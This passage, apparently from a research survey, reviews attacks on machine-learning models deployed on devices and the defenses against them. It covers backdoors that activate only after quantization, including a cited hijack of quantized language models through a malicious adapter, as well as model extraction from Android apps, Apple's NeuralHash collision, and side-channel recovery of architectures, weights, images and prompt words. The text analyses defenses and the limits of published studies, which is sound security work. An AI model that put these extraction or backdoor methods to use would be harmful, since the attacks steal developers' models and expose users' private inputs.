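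At full precision, neither NLLB nor M2M100 swapped any of the tested terms. When the quantization matched the attack, NLLB swapped 55.96% of the terms at 8 bits and 82.27% at 4 bits, while M2M100 swapped 83.32% at 8 bits and 85.02% at 4 bits.

The researchers then prepared both models for 8-bit quantization but compressed them to 4 bits. M2M100 swapped 86.44% of the terms at 8 bits but only about 5% to 6% under any of three 4-bit methods. The effect on M2M100 was therefore weak only when the attacker had guessed the wrong number of bits. NLLB swapped 83.99% at 8 bits, 46.33% under one 4-bit method and 5.12% under the other two. Whether the behavior survives depends on the method as well as the number of bits, because different methods place the permitted values differently.

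A buyer could try to exploit this by choosing an uncommon quantization method, but the NLLB results show that doing so may not be enough. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because each comes from a single run on artificial messages and NLLB's 8-bit result was 55.96% in one experiment and 83.99% in the other.

### Certifying the version on the device

Dardini and colleagues recommend testing the exact compressed model that the owner will install, and write that this would have exposed the behavior in all their experiments. That is plausible for the translation models, which swap most of the relevant terms without a trigger, but only if the test includes those terms. A general measure of translation quality fell only from 33.42 to 31.30 for M2M100 at 4 bits, which a buyer could easily attribute to compression.

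For image classifiers, testing the installed version would immediately reveal the attack that reduced ResNet18 to chance accuracy, and would reveal the attack on a single category if the tester checked each category separately. Testing would probably miss a backdoor with a trigger, as it does ordinary backdoors, because the quantization-activated ResNet18 lost only 0.57 points of clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet at 8 bits. Hong and colleagues also made models misclassify one chosen picture after quantization, which a test would catch only if it included that picture.

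Testing therefore has to go along with a search for unknown triggers, for which no reliable method exists yet, or with a mathematical guarantee. Evans and Tanner derived a guarantee of this kind. It uses the margin, which is the difference between the score of the correct category and the next-highest score. The classification of a picture can't change as long as

margin > √2 × L × size of the change in the weights

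where L is the model's sensitivity, the most that its scores can change per unit of change in the weights. For one picture with a margin of 2.55, removing 10% of the weights gave a value of 1.61 on the right-hand side, so the answer was safe. At 11% the value was 5.40 and the guarantee no longer held, although the answer did not actually change until 17%. The calculation relies on an estimate of L and covers one picture at a time. To rule out a backdoor, the owner would have to apply it to pictures with the trigger, which the owner doesn't have.

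A certificate also applies only to the version tested. The VGG16 model trained on CIFAR-10 would have passed even a test that used the right trigger at 32 and 8 bits, but failed it at 4 bits. A manufacturer that sells a product with different chips may need to test each compressed version separately, and again after every update. A digital signature can then ensure that the device runs the approved file.

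*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack on language models in which the main model and the quantization method are both clean. The attacker supplies only an adapter, a small set of additional weights that customizes the model, and doesn't need to know how the victim will quantize it. An owner who certifies the main model and later installs someone else's adapter would have to test the two together.

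## Models taken from phone apps

A digital signature can ensure that a device runs only the approved model, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying that model. An app that classifies pictures offline has to run the model on the phone, so the phone needs all of the model's weights. The developer usually includes the model file in the app package, which anyone can download, or has the app fetch it after installation.

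Ordinary encryption protects the file in storage and on its way to the phone, but the app can't calculate with encrypted weights. Multiplying a pixel's brightness by an encrypted weight, for example, gives a meaningless result. The app therefore has to decrypt the model before using it, which leaves a readable copy in the phone's memory. The phone's owner can look into that memory and may be the attacker, whereas on a server only the operator has that access. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, would avoid the decryption. However, *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a review of model extraction on devices, describes it as far too slow for real applications.

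### Models in 46,753 Android apps

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) made the first large measurement of how developers protect their models, published as *Mind Your Weight(s)*. They collected new and trending apps from Google Play and recently updated apps from two Chinese stores. Their program searched the apps for machine-learning software and model files, and treated a file as encrypted if its contents looked almost perfectly random.

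| Store | Apps collected | Apps with a model on the phone | Apps with encrypted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 12,711 | 178 | 47 (26%) |
| Tencent My App | 2,192 | 159 | 78 (49%) |
| 360 Mobile Assistant | 31,850 | 1,131 | 741 (66%) |
| Total | 46,753 | 1,468 | 866 (59%) |

The developers of the other 602 apps left their models readable to anyone who unpacked the app. The overall figure of 59% mostly reflects one Chinese store, which supplied 77% of the apps that contained models. On Google Play, only about a quarter of the apps had encrypted models, and that share may be slightly too high. When the researchers examined 23 of the 47 apps counted as encrypted there more closely, they found that two did not use encryption and one did not use machine learning.

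They then tested whether encryption kept the models secret while the apps were running. They selected 82 apps, got the machine-learning function to run in 29 of them, and obtained a readable model from 18. That is 62%, although the paper gives 66% and the conference slides give two-thirds. They couldn't run the function in the other 53 apps, many of which required a local phone number or bank account. The models in the 11 apps where extraction failed aren't necessarily safe, because the team deliberately used a simple method and allowed about two hours per app. One lending app encrypted each model and then encrypted them all again as a bundle, but the extra layer made no difference, since the app has to remove every layer before it can use a model.

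Many developers buy their models from specialist companies, which sell the same encrypted model to many customers. One model, which checks whether the camera sees a live person, was in 81 apps. The 18 extracted models appeared with the same protection in 347 apps, about 40% of all the apps with encrypted models. The researchers didn't test each of the 347. They also chose many of the 82 apps because their models were popular, which raises the number of affected apps and makes the 62% a poor estimate for protected apps in general.

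The researchers contacted 12 major vendors, including Google, Facebook, Tencent and SenseTime, and five replied. Four of these had shipped unencrypted models. One had not known that its models could leak, and another had not realized what a leak could lead to. The other two knew the risk but had no practical solution, and one of them was waiting for hardware support. The fifth vendor, whose encrypted models they had extracted, began internal discussions about better protection.

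Sun and colleagues estimate that stealing a model could save a thief $772,040 in development costs, but $725,000 of this is a year's salary for five engineers, and many models take less work. The market price is a better guide to a model's value. One supplier of face-recognition software charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a license that works offline.

### What other researchers could reproduce

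Nayan and colleagues repeated the search for unprotected models in about 210,000 Android app packages from 2020 onward. They found 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct. Developers had left 48.81% of all the models and 33.83% of the distinct ones unprotected, and the unprotected share rose between 2020 and 2023.

Nayan and colleagues call this consistent with the earlier study, but they compare their own figures, which count models, with a range that counts apps. In the earlier collection, 4,254 of 6,522 models were unprotected, which is 65% (the paper prints 77%). The first collection came mainly from one Chinese store and the second from a wider archive, so the fall from 65% to 49% doesn't show that developers had become more careful.

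The group also examined 25 published attacks and 25 defenses. They counted a project as reproduced if two graduate students could obtain the published results within a week. The table sorts the projects by the first approach that Nayan and colleagues list for each.

| Approach | Attacks reproduced | Defenses reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| App package or phone memory | 3 of 4 | 10 of 13 |
| Data moving through the hardware or leaking from it | 2 of 14 | 2 of 7 |
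| Queries and answers | 3 of 7 | 4 of 5 |
| Total | 8 of 25 | 16 of 25 |

Missing code explains most of the failures. The researchers found code for only 10 of the attacks and 18 of the defenses, and they reproduced all but two of each set. The low totals are therefore weak evidence that the published results are wrong, but many of those results are hard to check without code.

The group usually reproduced results on the models from the original papers. Of the five attacks it tried on models from real apps, only the simplest, the search for unprotected files, succeeded. The group also tried to extract ten encrypted models from memory, as the earlier study had done, but recovered no complete model. Some apps would not run under the test software, some never used their model, and others required a foreign phone number or a bank account. The remaining attacks couldn't handle the apps' file formats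 or required outdated hardware. Several of these obstacles arose before the attack began, so the failures are little evidence of how secure the models are. Of the four defenses the group tried, only standard encryption worked on models from real apps.

Nayan and colleagues also point out that a thief may be unable to use an extracted model without knowing what input it expects and what its outputs mean. Another result from 2024 weakens this objection. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a systematic review by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues from May 2026, describes a test in which an automated program reused the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 apps (82.73%). The program ran each model together with the parts of the app that the model needs, so a thief wouldn't have to work out the input format.

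The review covers 61 papers published from 2019 to 2025, and the largest count of apps in it is still the one by Nayan and colleagues. Of the 44 papers on defenses, 27 aim to protect the model as property and none addresses adversarial examples, although 6 of the 17 papers on attacks do. This gap is partly due to how the review selected papers, since it omits Costa and Pinto's 2024 tests of adversarial training on microcontrollers. But it also fits vendors' concern with ownership, which is only part of the security problem.

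### Using a copy to cause errors

A model extracted from an app is a surrogate with 100% fidelity, so an adversarial example that fools it will also fool the app, unless differences in the camera or image preprocessing change the result. By comparison, the copies of microcontroller models that Huckelberry and colleagues trained using only the original models' outputs reached a fidelity of only 82% to 84%.

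Many models in phone apps, however, come in a compact form that can classify pictures but can't calculate gradients, so taking the file doesn't immediately give an attacker white-box access. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a 2024 study that converted 92.6% of 244 such models into a form that can calculate gradients. Attacks using the converted models succeeded in 89.03% of cases, compared with 10.23% for black-box attacks. The difference would be smaller with a stronger black-box method. Another attack in the review, which trains a substitute model on the app's answers, had an average success rate of 66.60% on ten real apps.

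An attacker can sometimes find a good surrogate in a public model library, because developers often adapt a ready-made model to their task and the result still resembles the original. *Robustness of on-device models* (2021) reports that attacks using similar public models as surrogates succeeded against all ten Android apps tested. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, these attacks succeeded more than three times as often as attacks made without knowledge of the original.

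The consequences of copying a model depend on what the app uses it for. Of the 1,468 apps with models in the 2020 study, 872 contained software that checks for a live person, and more than 100 offered banking or loans. Sun and colleagues warn that someone with a copied model could take out a loan in another person's name. They did not test this, and a lender may check more than the applicant's face.

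An attacker can also alter a copied model and distribute it in a modified app. In a 2021 study covered by the review, researchers added backdoors to the models in 54 of 116 apps without retraining the models. A signature check can stop this tampering, but only if the user's phone checks for the original developer's signature.

### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple announced a system for detecting known images of child sexual abuse among photos that users upload to iCloud, its online storage service. One part, NeuralHash, is a neural network on the phone that turns each picture into a hash. Unlike an ordinary file hash, this one is meant to stay the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. Apple (2021) stated that NeuralHash is not a classifier, which is strictly correct because the network is used to match pictures with known ones, not to assign them to categories.

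On August 18 a user of the code-sharing site GitHub published a version of Apple's NeuralHash network recovered from iOS, the iPhone's operating system. Within hours, someone else presented two clearly different pictures with the same hash, according to Motherboard's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions*. The security expert Schneier (2021) writes in *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* that the network was already in an earlier release, iOS 14.3.

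Apple replied that this was a generic version, not the final one for iCloud. It also said that it had never meant the algorithm to be secret and had included it in the operating system so that researchers could inspect it. The system would flag an account only after 30 matches. A second, private hash on Apple's servers would then check the pictures, and employees would look at them before Apple reported anyone. Matthew Green, who teaches cryptography at Johns Hopkins University, told Motherboard that he expected the final version to have such collisions too.

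Apple had compared 100 million ordinary photos with the database and found three false matches. This test measures how often matches occur by accident, not how easily someone with the network can produce one on purpose. Random noise differs from a worst-case perturbation in the same way. Apple's document gives deliberately altered pictures as the reason for the second check.

Unlike NeuralHash, that check stays on the server, so an attacker can't copy it and test pictures on it. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean* notes that it helps only if two pictures that match under the first hash rarely match under the second, and that Apple had not published figures on this. Apple had described the second check about a week before the collision, but Schneier (2021), in *More on Apple’s iPhone Backdoor*, doubted that it was part of the original design, because the original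 specification did not discuss it.

Apple never deployed the system. It dropped the plan in December 2022 after criticism over privacy, according to CNN's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos* (2022). IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023) reports that Apple's director of user privacy cited the risks of new openings for data thieves and of bulk surveillance.

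### What each protection can and can't do

| Protection | What it prevents | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Copying a readable file from the app package | A little computing time and the management of keys | The readable model in memory |
| Obfuscation | Easy reading and editing of the model | Development work, sometimes a larger app | Running the model as it is |
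| Protected hardware | Reading the model from memory with ordinary software | Speed, memory and adaptation to each type of device | Physical leakage and data passed to other chips |
| Splitting between phone and server | Copying the part on the server | A network connection, delay and server costs | The part on the phone and the data sent from it |
| Watermarking | Nothing directly, but it can help to prove theft | Expertise and a change to the model before release | Copying and private use of the copy |

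Encryption adds little delay. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1-megabyte file on a Pixel 6 phone in 0.02 seconds. They suspect that many developers still don't use it because the available tools work only with one vendor's products or one type of model. Researchers have built most of their solutions for the TensorFlow format, which accounted for only about 7% of the models Nayan and colleagues collected. Encryption also prevents mass copying. In the 2020 study, researchers could scan tens of thousands of apps automatically for readable models, but had to work through the encrypted ones one by one. However, when dozens of apps share a model, an attacker may need to extract it from only one of them.

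Obfuscation makes a model harder to understand by removing meaningful names or disguising its structure. Sun and colleagues note that a thief can still use the obfuscated model as a black box. In one variant, the developer adds an extra input to the model, and a stolen copy gives wrong answers unless that input receives a secret token.

An app can decrypt its model inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor whose memory the phone's ordinary software can't read. These environments are slow and have little memory, and they can't easily use the graphics chip, which 54% of the apps with models in the 2020 study relied on. Researchers have tried to keep the sensitive layers inside and send the heavy calculations to the graphics chip in disguised form. Nayan and colleagues reproduced one such system, but preparing a model took five manual steps, and its developers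 had tested the prototype on only one type of board. *THEMIS*, a paper on protecting models after release, lists the difficulty of supporting other companies' models and limited adoption on phones as obstacles, but says newer graphics chips with their own protected areas may help. Tsiatsikas and colleagues add that some protected environments leave data unencrypted in the phone's main memory, where someone with physical access could read it. The chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions can also reveal a model.

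Splitting a model between the phone and a server keeps part of it permanently out of the attacker's reach, but the app no longer works offline. The phone sends the server intermediate results instead of the user's picture, but this protects the picture less than one might expect. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, researchers have reconstructed recognizable pictures from such results after as many as 42 layers of processing.

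A watermark is a hidden mark that identifies the owner's model. One type works like a harmless backdoor. The owner trains the model to give prearranged answers to a few secret inputs, and a competitor's model that gives the same answers is probably a copy. However, a thief can retrain the copy to make it look different. *THEMIS* adds that many app developers lack the expertise to build in a watermark, and that app stores can't do it for them with existing methods because the finished models are read-only and can't be trained further. A watermark also doesn't help against an attacker who keeps the copy private and uses it only to prepare adversarial examples.

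A developer whose app makes security decisions therefore has to plan for an attacker who already has the model. Sun and colleagues call for more research on defenses that work under this assumption. Adversarial training is one candidate, because researchers can test it with full knowledge of the model. Another is a second check on a server, as in Apple's design, at least for apps that already need a connection, such as lending services.

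## Models read from a chip's electromagnetic emissions

Encryption and protected memory can keep an attacker from reading a model file, but the chip must still calculate with the weights, and someone close to it can measure the physical effects. These side-channel attacks date from the 1990s, when researchers used them to extract secret keys from smartcards. With neural networks, an attacker may want the architecture (the number, types and settings of the layers), the weights, or the inputs, such as camera images. An attack that recovers one of these may reveal nothing about the other two.

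### Why layers leave different traces

A chip stores numbers as bits. Changing a bit moves electric charge, which uses power and briefly alters the magnetic field around the chip. Changing a stored value from 0000 to 1111 flips four bits and usually has a stronger effect than changing it from 0000 to 0001, which flips one. A recording of the power use or the magnetic field therefore depends on the operations and the numbers involved. AdvScan, the detector by Paul and Zuzak, uses the same effect as a defense.

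The type of layer determines the overall pattern. A convolutional layer moves a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture and repeats the same multiplications at every position. A pooling layer, which shrinks the picture by keeping only the largest or average value in each small area, has no weights. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of side-channel attacks, convolutions appear in a recording as repetitive patterns with characteristic peaks, and ReLU steps as sharp spikes. Counting the layers this way is harder on chips that do many calculations in parallel.

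A layer's settings also matter, largely because they change the number of multiplications. If a filter of height h and width w moves one pixel at a time across a grayscale picture of height H and width W, then:

multiplications = h × w × (H − h + 1) × (W − w + 1)

Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels*, recorded the electromagnetic emissions of a commercial Xilinx chip as it applied two filters to a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The 2-by-2 filter needs 198,916 multiplications and the 1-by-4 filter needs 198,016. The recordings looked almost the same but differed slightly in length. The group also compared a 3-by-4 filter with a 4-by-3 filter on a picture of 28 by 28 pixels. Both need 7,800 multiplications, yet the recordings were distinguishable, so the number of multiplications isn't the only thing that affects them.

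### Identifying one layer at a time

*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) recovered neural-network architectures from Google's Edge TPU, a chip that runs 8-bit networks on small devices. Google has not published the chip's internal design.

Many earlier attacks trained a program on recordings of known networks, and such a program fails if the target has a combination of settings that was not in its training data. The number of combinations grows too quickly for the training data to cover them all. For a network with 5 layers, each with 10 possible configurations, there are 10⁵, or 100,000, combinations. An attacker who identifies the layers one at a time needs only 10 comparisons for each, or 50 in total.

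A layer's emissions also depend on the layers before it, so the same 10 reference recordings would not work for every layer. Kurian and colleagues show this with two networks whose pooling layers are identical but follow convolutional layers with 8 and 32 filters. The pooling layer that follows 32 filters processes four times as much data, and its recording looks very different.

The researchers therefore made new references as they went. They compared the unknown network's recording with recordings of candidate first layers and chose the best match. The next candidates all started with that layer and differed only in the second. They repeated this for each layer to the end of the recording.

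The published list for the Edge TPU has 5,528 possible configurations per layer. For a 28-layer network, searching all combinations would mean considering 5,528²⁸ networks, a number with 105 digits, while searching layer by layer takes 154,784 comparisons. Each layer took about 3 hours, so a 28-layer network would take about three and a half days and a 242-layer network about a month. The list omits 1-by-1 filters, which MobileNet and ResNet-50 use extensively, so the search behind the results presumably covered more than 5,528 configurations per layer.

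### What the 99.91% measures

The group tested 18 ready-made networks for the Edge TPU, with 28 to 242 layers. The networks classify pictures, detect objects, divide pictures into regions or estimate body poses. The attack recovered all the layer settings of 14 networks and 99.4% to 99.7% of the settings of the other four, for an average of 99.91%.

MobileNet V2, for example, has 308 settings in 63 layers. The attack got one setting wrong, reading a layer with 965 units as having 963. The percentage doesn't measure how often a copy gives the right answer, because the researchers recovered no weights and so had no working copy to test.

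NC State's press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, nevertheless said that the technique could recreate a stolen model with 99.91% accuracy. In it, co-author Aydin Aysu said the team had recreated "the functional AI model, or a very close surrogate". The paper supports a narrower claim, and lists as a limitation that the technique does not recover the weights. Two networks with identical settings can do different jobs, such as recognizing birds and recognizing road signs, because their weights hold what they have learned. A thief who has only the architecture still has to train the network or obtain the weights some other way.

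The 99.91% also leaves out some of the connections between layers. In 17 of the 18 networks, the output of one layer can skip ahead and join that of a later one. The emissions revealed where outputs were joined, but not which earlier layer had supplied the second output. The researchers could find the source for layers that add two outputs together by setting the weights of earlier layers to zero and checking whether activity fell. Doing this to someone else's model would require a further attack, which they did not carry out. The method did not work for layers that place outputs side by side, which 13 of the networks contain. In the evaluation, the researchers assumed the attacker had guessed the connections correctly.

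They also report that an error in one layer did not affect the results for later layers. This is plausible when the error is 963 units instead of 965, but their pooling example suggests that mistaking 32 filters for 8 would make all the later references misleading.

The attack requires laboratory equipment and physical access to the device while the network is running. The researchers also had to remove the cooling fan and heat sink. The attacker must be able to submit inputs to the network but doesn't need to see its answers. The attacker must also be able to run thousands of other models on the same device. This is easy on the development board used in the tests, but a finished product may accept only the maker's own models. NC State's release lists access to a second device with the same specifications as a condition. That device could run the other models.

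The architecture is less of a secret when a developer uses a standard network such as MobileNet, because the design is already public. But Horváth, Lauret and colleagues point out that an attacker who recognizes the design can try its published weights as a substitute for the real ones, or build a better surrogate for making adversarial examples. The attacks on Android apps that used similar public models show that this can work.

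Kurian and colleagues reported the vulnerability to Google. In their paper, they thank six Google employees for feedback and list a Google research program among their funders, but neither the paper nor the press release quotes a response from the company.

### Recovering weights from Nvidia boards

The earliest attacks on weights targeted simpler chips, which carry out one step at a time. CSI-NN, published in 2019, recovered architectures and weights from microcontrollers, although Kurian and colleagues note that it failed to extract weights from a 32-bit microcontroller. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) extended weight recovery to graphics chips, which run many calculations at once, in two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. It assumes that the attacker already knows the architecture.

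The attack works because a chip must add up the products in a long weighted sum in steps, and each subtotal depends on only one or a few new weights. The attacker guesses a weight, calculates the subtotals it would produce for known inputs, and checks whether they fit the recorded emissions.

Suppose the weight is either 3 or 5, the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and emissions are stronger when more bits of the result are 1. A weight of 3 gives 3, 6 and 9, or 0011, 0110 and 1001 in binary, each with two 1s. A weight of 5 gives 5, 10 and 15, or 0101, 1010 and 1111, with two, two and four 1s. If the third recording is stronger than the other two, 5 is the better guess. Real recordings are so noisy that the difference becomes visible only over hundreds of thousands or millions of them.

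As in TPUXtract, solving one part at a time keeps the search manageable. Nine 8-bit weights have 256⁹ possible combinations, but guessing them one at a time means testing at most 2,304 candidates (9 × 256).

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Time to make the recordings | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to prepare them for analysis | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
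| Analysis time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Recordings needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Values recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

The attack recovered only a small part of its target, EfficientNet-B0, because the model has millions of weights. Recovering each weight takes 6 minutes, so a million would take more than 11 years on one computer, though the work can be split among many computers. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues write that they lacked the resources to extract the full model, but that a well-funded company or state could do it.

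After the first layer, the Orin Nano combines four 8-bit weights in a single step for efficiency, so an attacker has to guess all four together. That makes about 4.3 billion possible combinations, compared with 256 for a single weight, and the researchers did not go beyond the first layer.

The Jetson Nano test used random weights rather than trained ones. It shows that the chip leaks information about weights, but trained weights are distributed differently and may be harder to recover. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026) reports that no known attack has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device, and describes difficulties that arise in extracting weights but not secret keys.

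Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow guidelines for preventing physical access and information leakage. This leaves the problem largely to the companies that build the boards into their products, which can't control who opens those products after they are sold.

### How errors build up

In many published attacks, researchers recover only a single 3-by-3 filter, which has nine weights, and assume they could recover the rest of the network too. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues dispute this because an attacker needs the first layer's outputs to attack the second, and must calculate them from weights that may be slightly wrong. In their example, MobileNet, each value in the second layer depends on 27 filters in the first, so the variance of the error grows 27-fold and the typical error becomes about five times as large.

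The group simulated imperfect copies by adding random errors to the weights of trained networks. MobileNet's accuracy stayed above 77.8% only if the correlation between the copied and original weights exceeded 0.9994. DenseNet-121, which has more than four times as many layers, stayed above 80% with a correlation of 0.997, so the design matters as well as the depth. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues put the best extraction accuracy so far at 99.75%, and conclude that current methods can't copy MobileNet accurately enough. This comparison is approximate, because correlation and extraction accuracy aren't necessarily the same measure.

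The attacker in the simulation also cannot repair the copy. Someone with suitable pictures could continue training from the imperfect weights. An attacker who only wants to make adversarial examples may not need an accurate copy, as the attacks using copied microcontroller models showed.

### Recovering what the camera saw

Weights stay the same from one run to the next, so an attacker can combine millions of recordings to recover them. A camera picture usually passes through the network only once, which leaves a single recording. According to Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, recovering the exact input values also requires knowing the architecture and the weights. Someone stealing a model can measure their own device at leisure, but someone after private pictures has to measure a device while another person is using it. An attack that involves removing the fan is hard to hide from that person.

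In *Leaking at the Edge* (2026), Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed pictures from the emissions of the Edge TPU, the chip that TPUXtract also targeted. They built a dedicated measurement setup and used a profiled attack, which learns from earlier recordings how the emissions relate to the data. A generative neural network then helped to produce the pictures. The attack worked on several network architectures. Because a generative network can add plausible details that were never in the recording, a sharp picture of a face shows that the attack can identify a person only if it matches the face the camera captured.

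An attacker may not need to reconstruct the whole input. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues trained a program to recognize handwritten digits from a chip's emissions, without using the network's architecture or weights. It identified 886 of 1,000 digits, compared with about 100 expected from guessing. *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions* (2025) likewise presents an attack meant to infer private attributes of an input rather than reconstruct it. Both methods need labeled recordings for training, so the attacker has to decide in advance which attributes to look for.

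Language models on small devices also leak information. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), an attack recovered the secret word in a user's prompt from 88.7% of the recordings. Every prompt asked the model to say "hello" followed by one word, so the test doesn't show how well the attack would recover an ordinary conversation. The recovery program had not been trained on that phrasing, however, so it can generalize to some extent. Some of its errors were close to the correct word, such as "influen" for "influenza".

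### Masking, shuffling, noise and shielding

Masking splits each secret number into random parts. For a weight of 5, the chip might use 17 and −12 in one run and −3 and 8 in the next. Each pair adds up to 5, but neither number alone reveals the weight, so the attacker's predictions no longer fit the recordings. Masking requires at least two multiplications instead of one and new random numbers for every run. ReLU is harder to mask because the chip must compute whether the total is positive without adding the parts together.

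Shuffling randomizes the order of the multiplications. If nine weights are shuffled, a given weight is in a given position in only one run out of nine. This reduces the attacker's signal to a ninth, and because noise averages out only with the square root of the number of recordings, the attacker needs about 81 times as many. One day of recording on the Orin Nano would become almost three months, unless the attacker found a way to work out the order. Shuffling suits chips that do multiplications one after another, but not the highly parallel Edge TPU.

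Added noise follows the same square-root rule, so doubling the noise means the attacker needs four times as many recordings. This increase could be manageable in an attack like TPUXtract, which used only one recording per candidate. Kurian and colleagues suggest inserting dummy operations between layers, which would also shift the later layers in time and disrupt the matching. They did not test this or any of their other proposed countermeasures.

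Shielding weakens the emissions outside the device. This helps against an attacker who can only get near it, but one who can remove a heat sink can probably remove a metal cover too. Shielding also doesn't prevent an attacker from taking measurements of the power supply.

The BarraCUDA paper lists all four methods as possible defenses and says that masking slows the chip, but gives no measurements. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues also mention lower speed and greater chip area but don't quantify either.

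### A defense tested on the Edge TPU

*No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) reports the measured overhead of a defense that combines random choice with special training. The developer trains several versions of each protected layer, with different weights but nearly the same function, and the device picks one version of each at random for every input. With two versions of each of three layers, there are eight (2³) possible networks. The developer can add this protection to existing chips without changing the hardware or its built-in software.

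The researchers measured leakage by comparing recordings made with one fixed input to recordings made with random inputs. They expressed the difference as a score, where anything above 4.5 counts as detectable leakage. The table shows how much the defense reduced the highest score in each layer and how much overhead it added.

| Network | Protection | Accuracy | Time per input | Model size | Leakage reduction, first layer | Leakage reduction, later layers |
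|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | Both layers, 2 versions | 96.6% → 97.2% | 2.2 → 7.5 ms | 0.49 → 1.11 MB | 1.9% | 67.6% |
| Ten-category picture classifier | All convolutional and fully connected layers, 2 versions | 72.4% → 71.9% | 2.2 → 5.7 ms | 1.13 → 2.33 MB | 10.1% | 48.3% to 92.6% |
| EfficientNet | First two layers, 3 versions | 87.4% → 87.1% | 19.5 → 62.0 ms | 5.46 → 5.69 MB | 71.4% | 48.8% to 76.9% |

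The defense hardly changed accuracy, and protecting only two layers kept EfficientNet small. The loss of speed is more serious. EfficientNet could process about 51 pictures a second without the defense and 16 with it, which is too slow for a camera that delivers 20 or 30.

The leakage remained well above the threshold. In the digit classifier's second layer, the score fell from 312 to 101. The score grows with the square root of the number of recordings, so an attacker could make up for this reduction with about nine and a half times as many recordings, which would slow the attack but not prevent it.

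In a stronger version of the defense, with eight versions of each layer and weights that differed more, most of the second layer scored below 4.5. The low scores partly reflect the use of 20,000 recordings instead of 100,000, which by itself cuts the score by more than half. The first layer still reached 42. The researchers attribute this to leakage from the inputs, which the defense doesn't protect.

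The researchers measured leakage but did not try to extract weights from a protected model, so the extra effort a real attacker would need is an estimate. The defense also assumes the attacker already knows the layer settings. The researchers did not test whether the defense would hinder TPUXtract, their earlier attack on the same chip.
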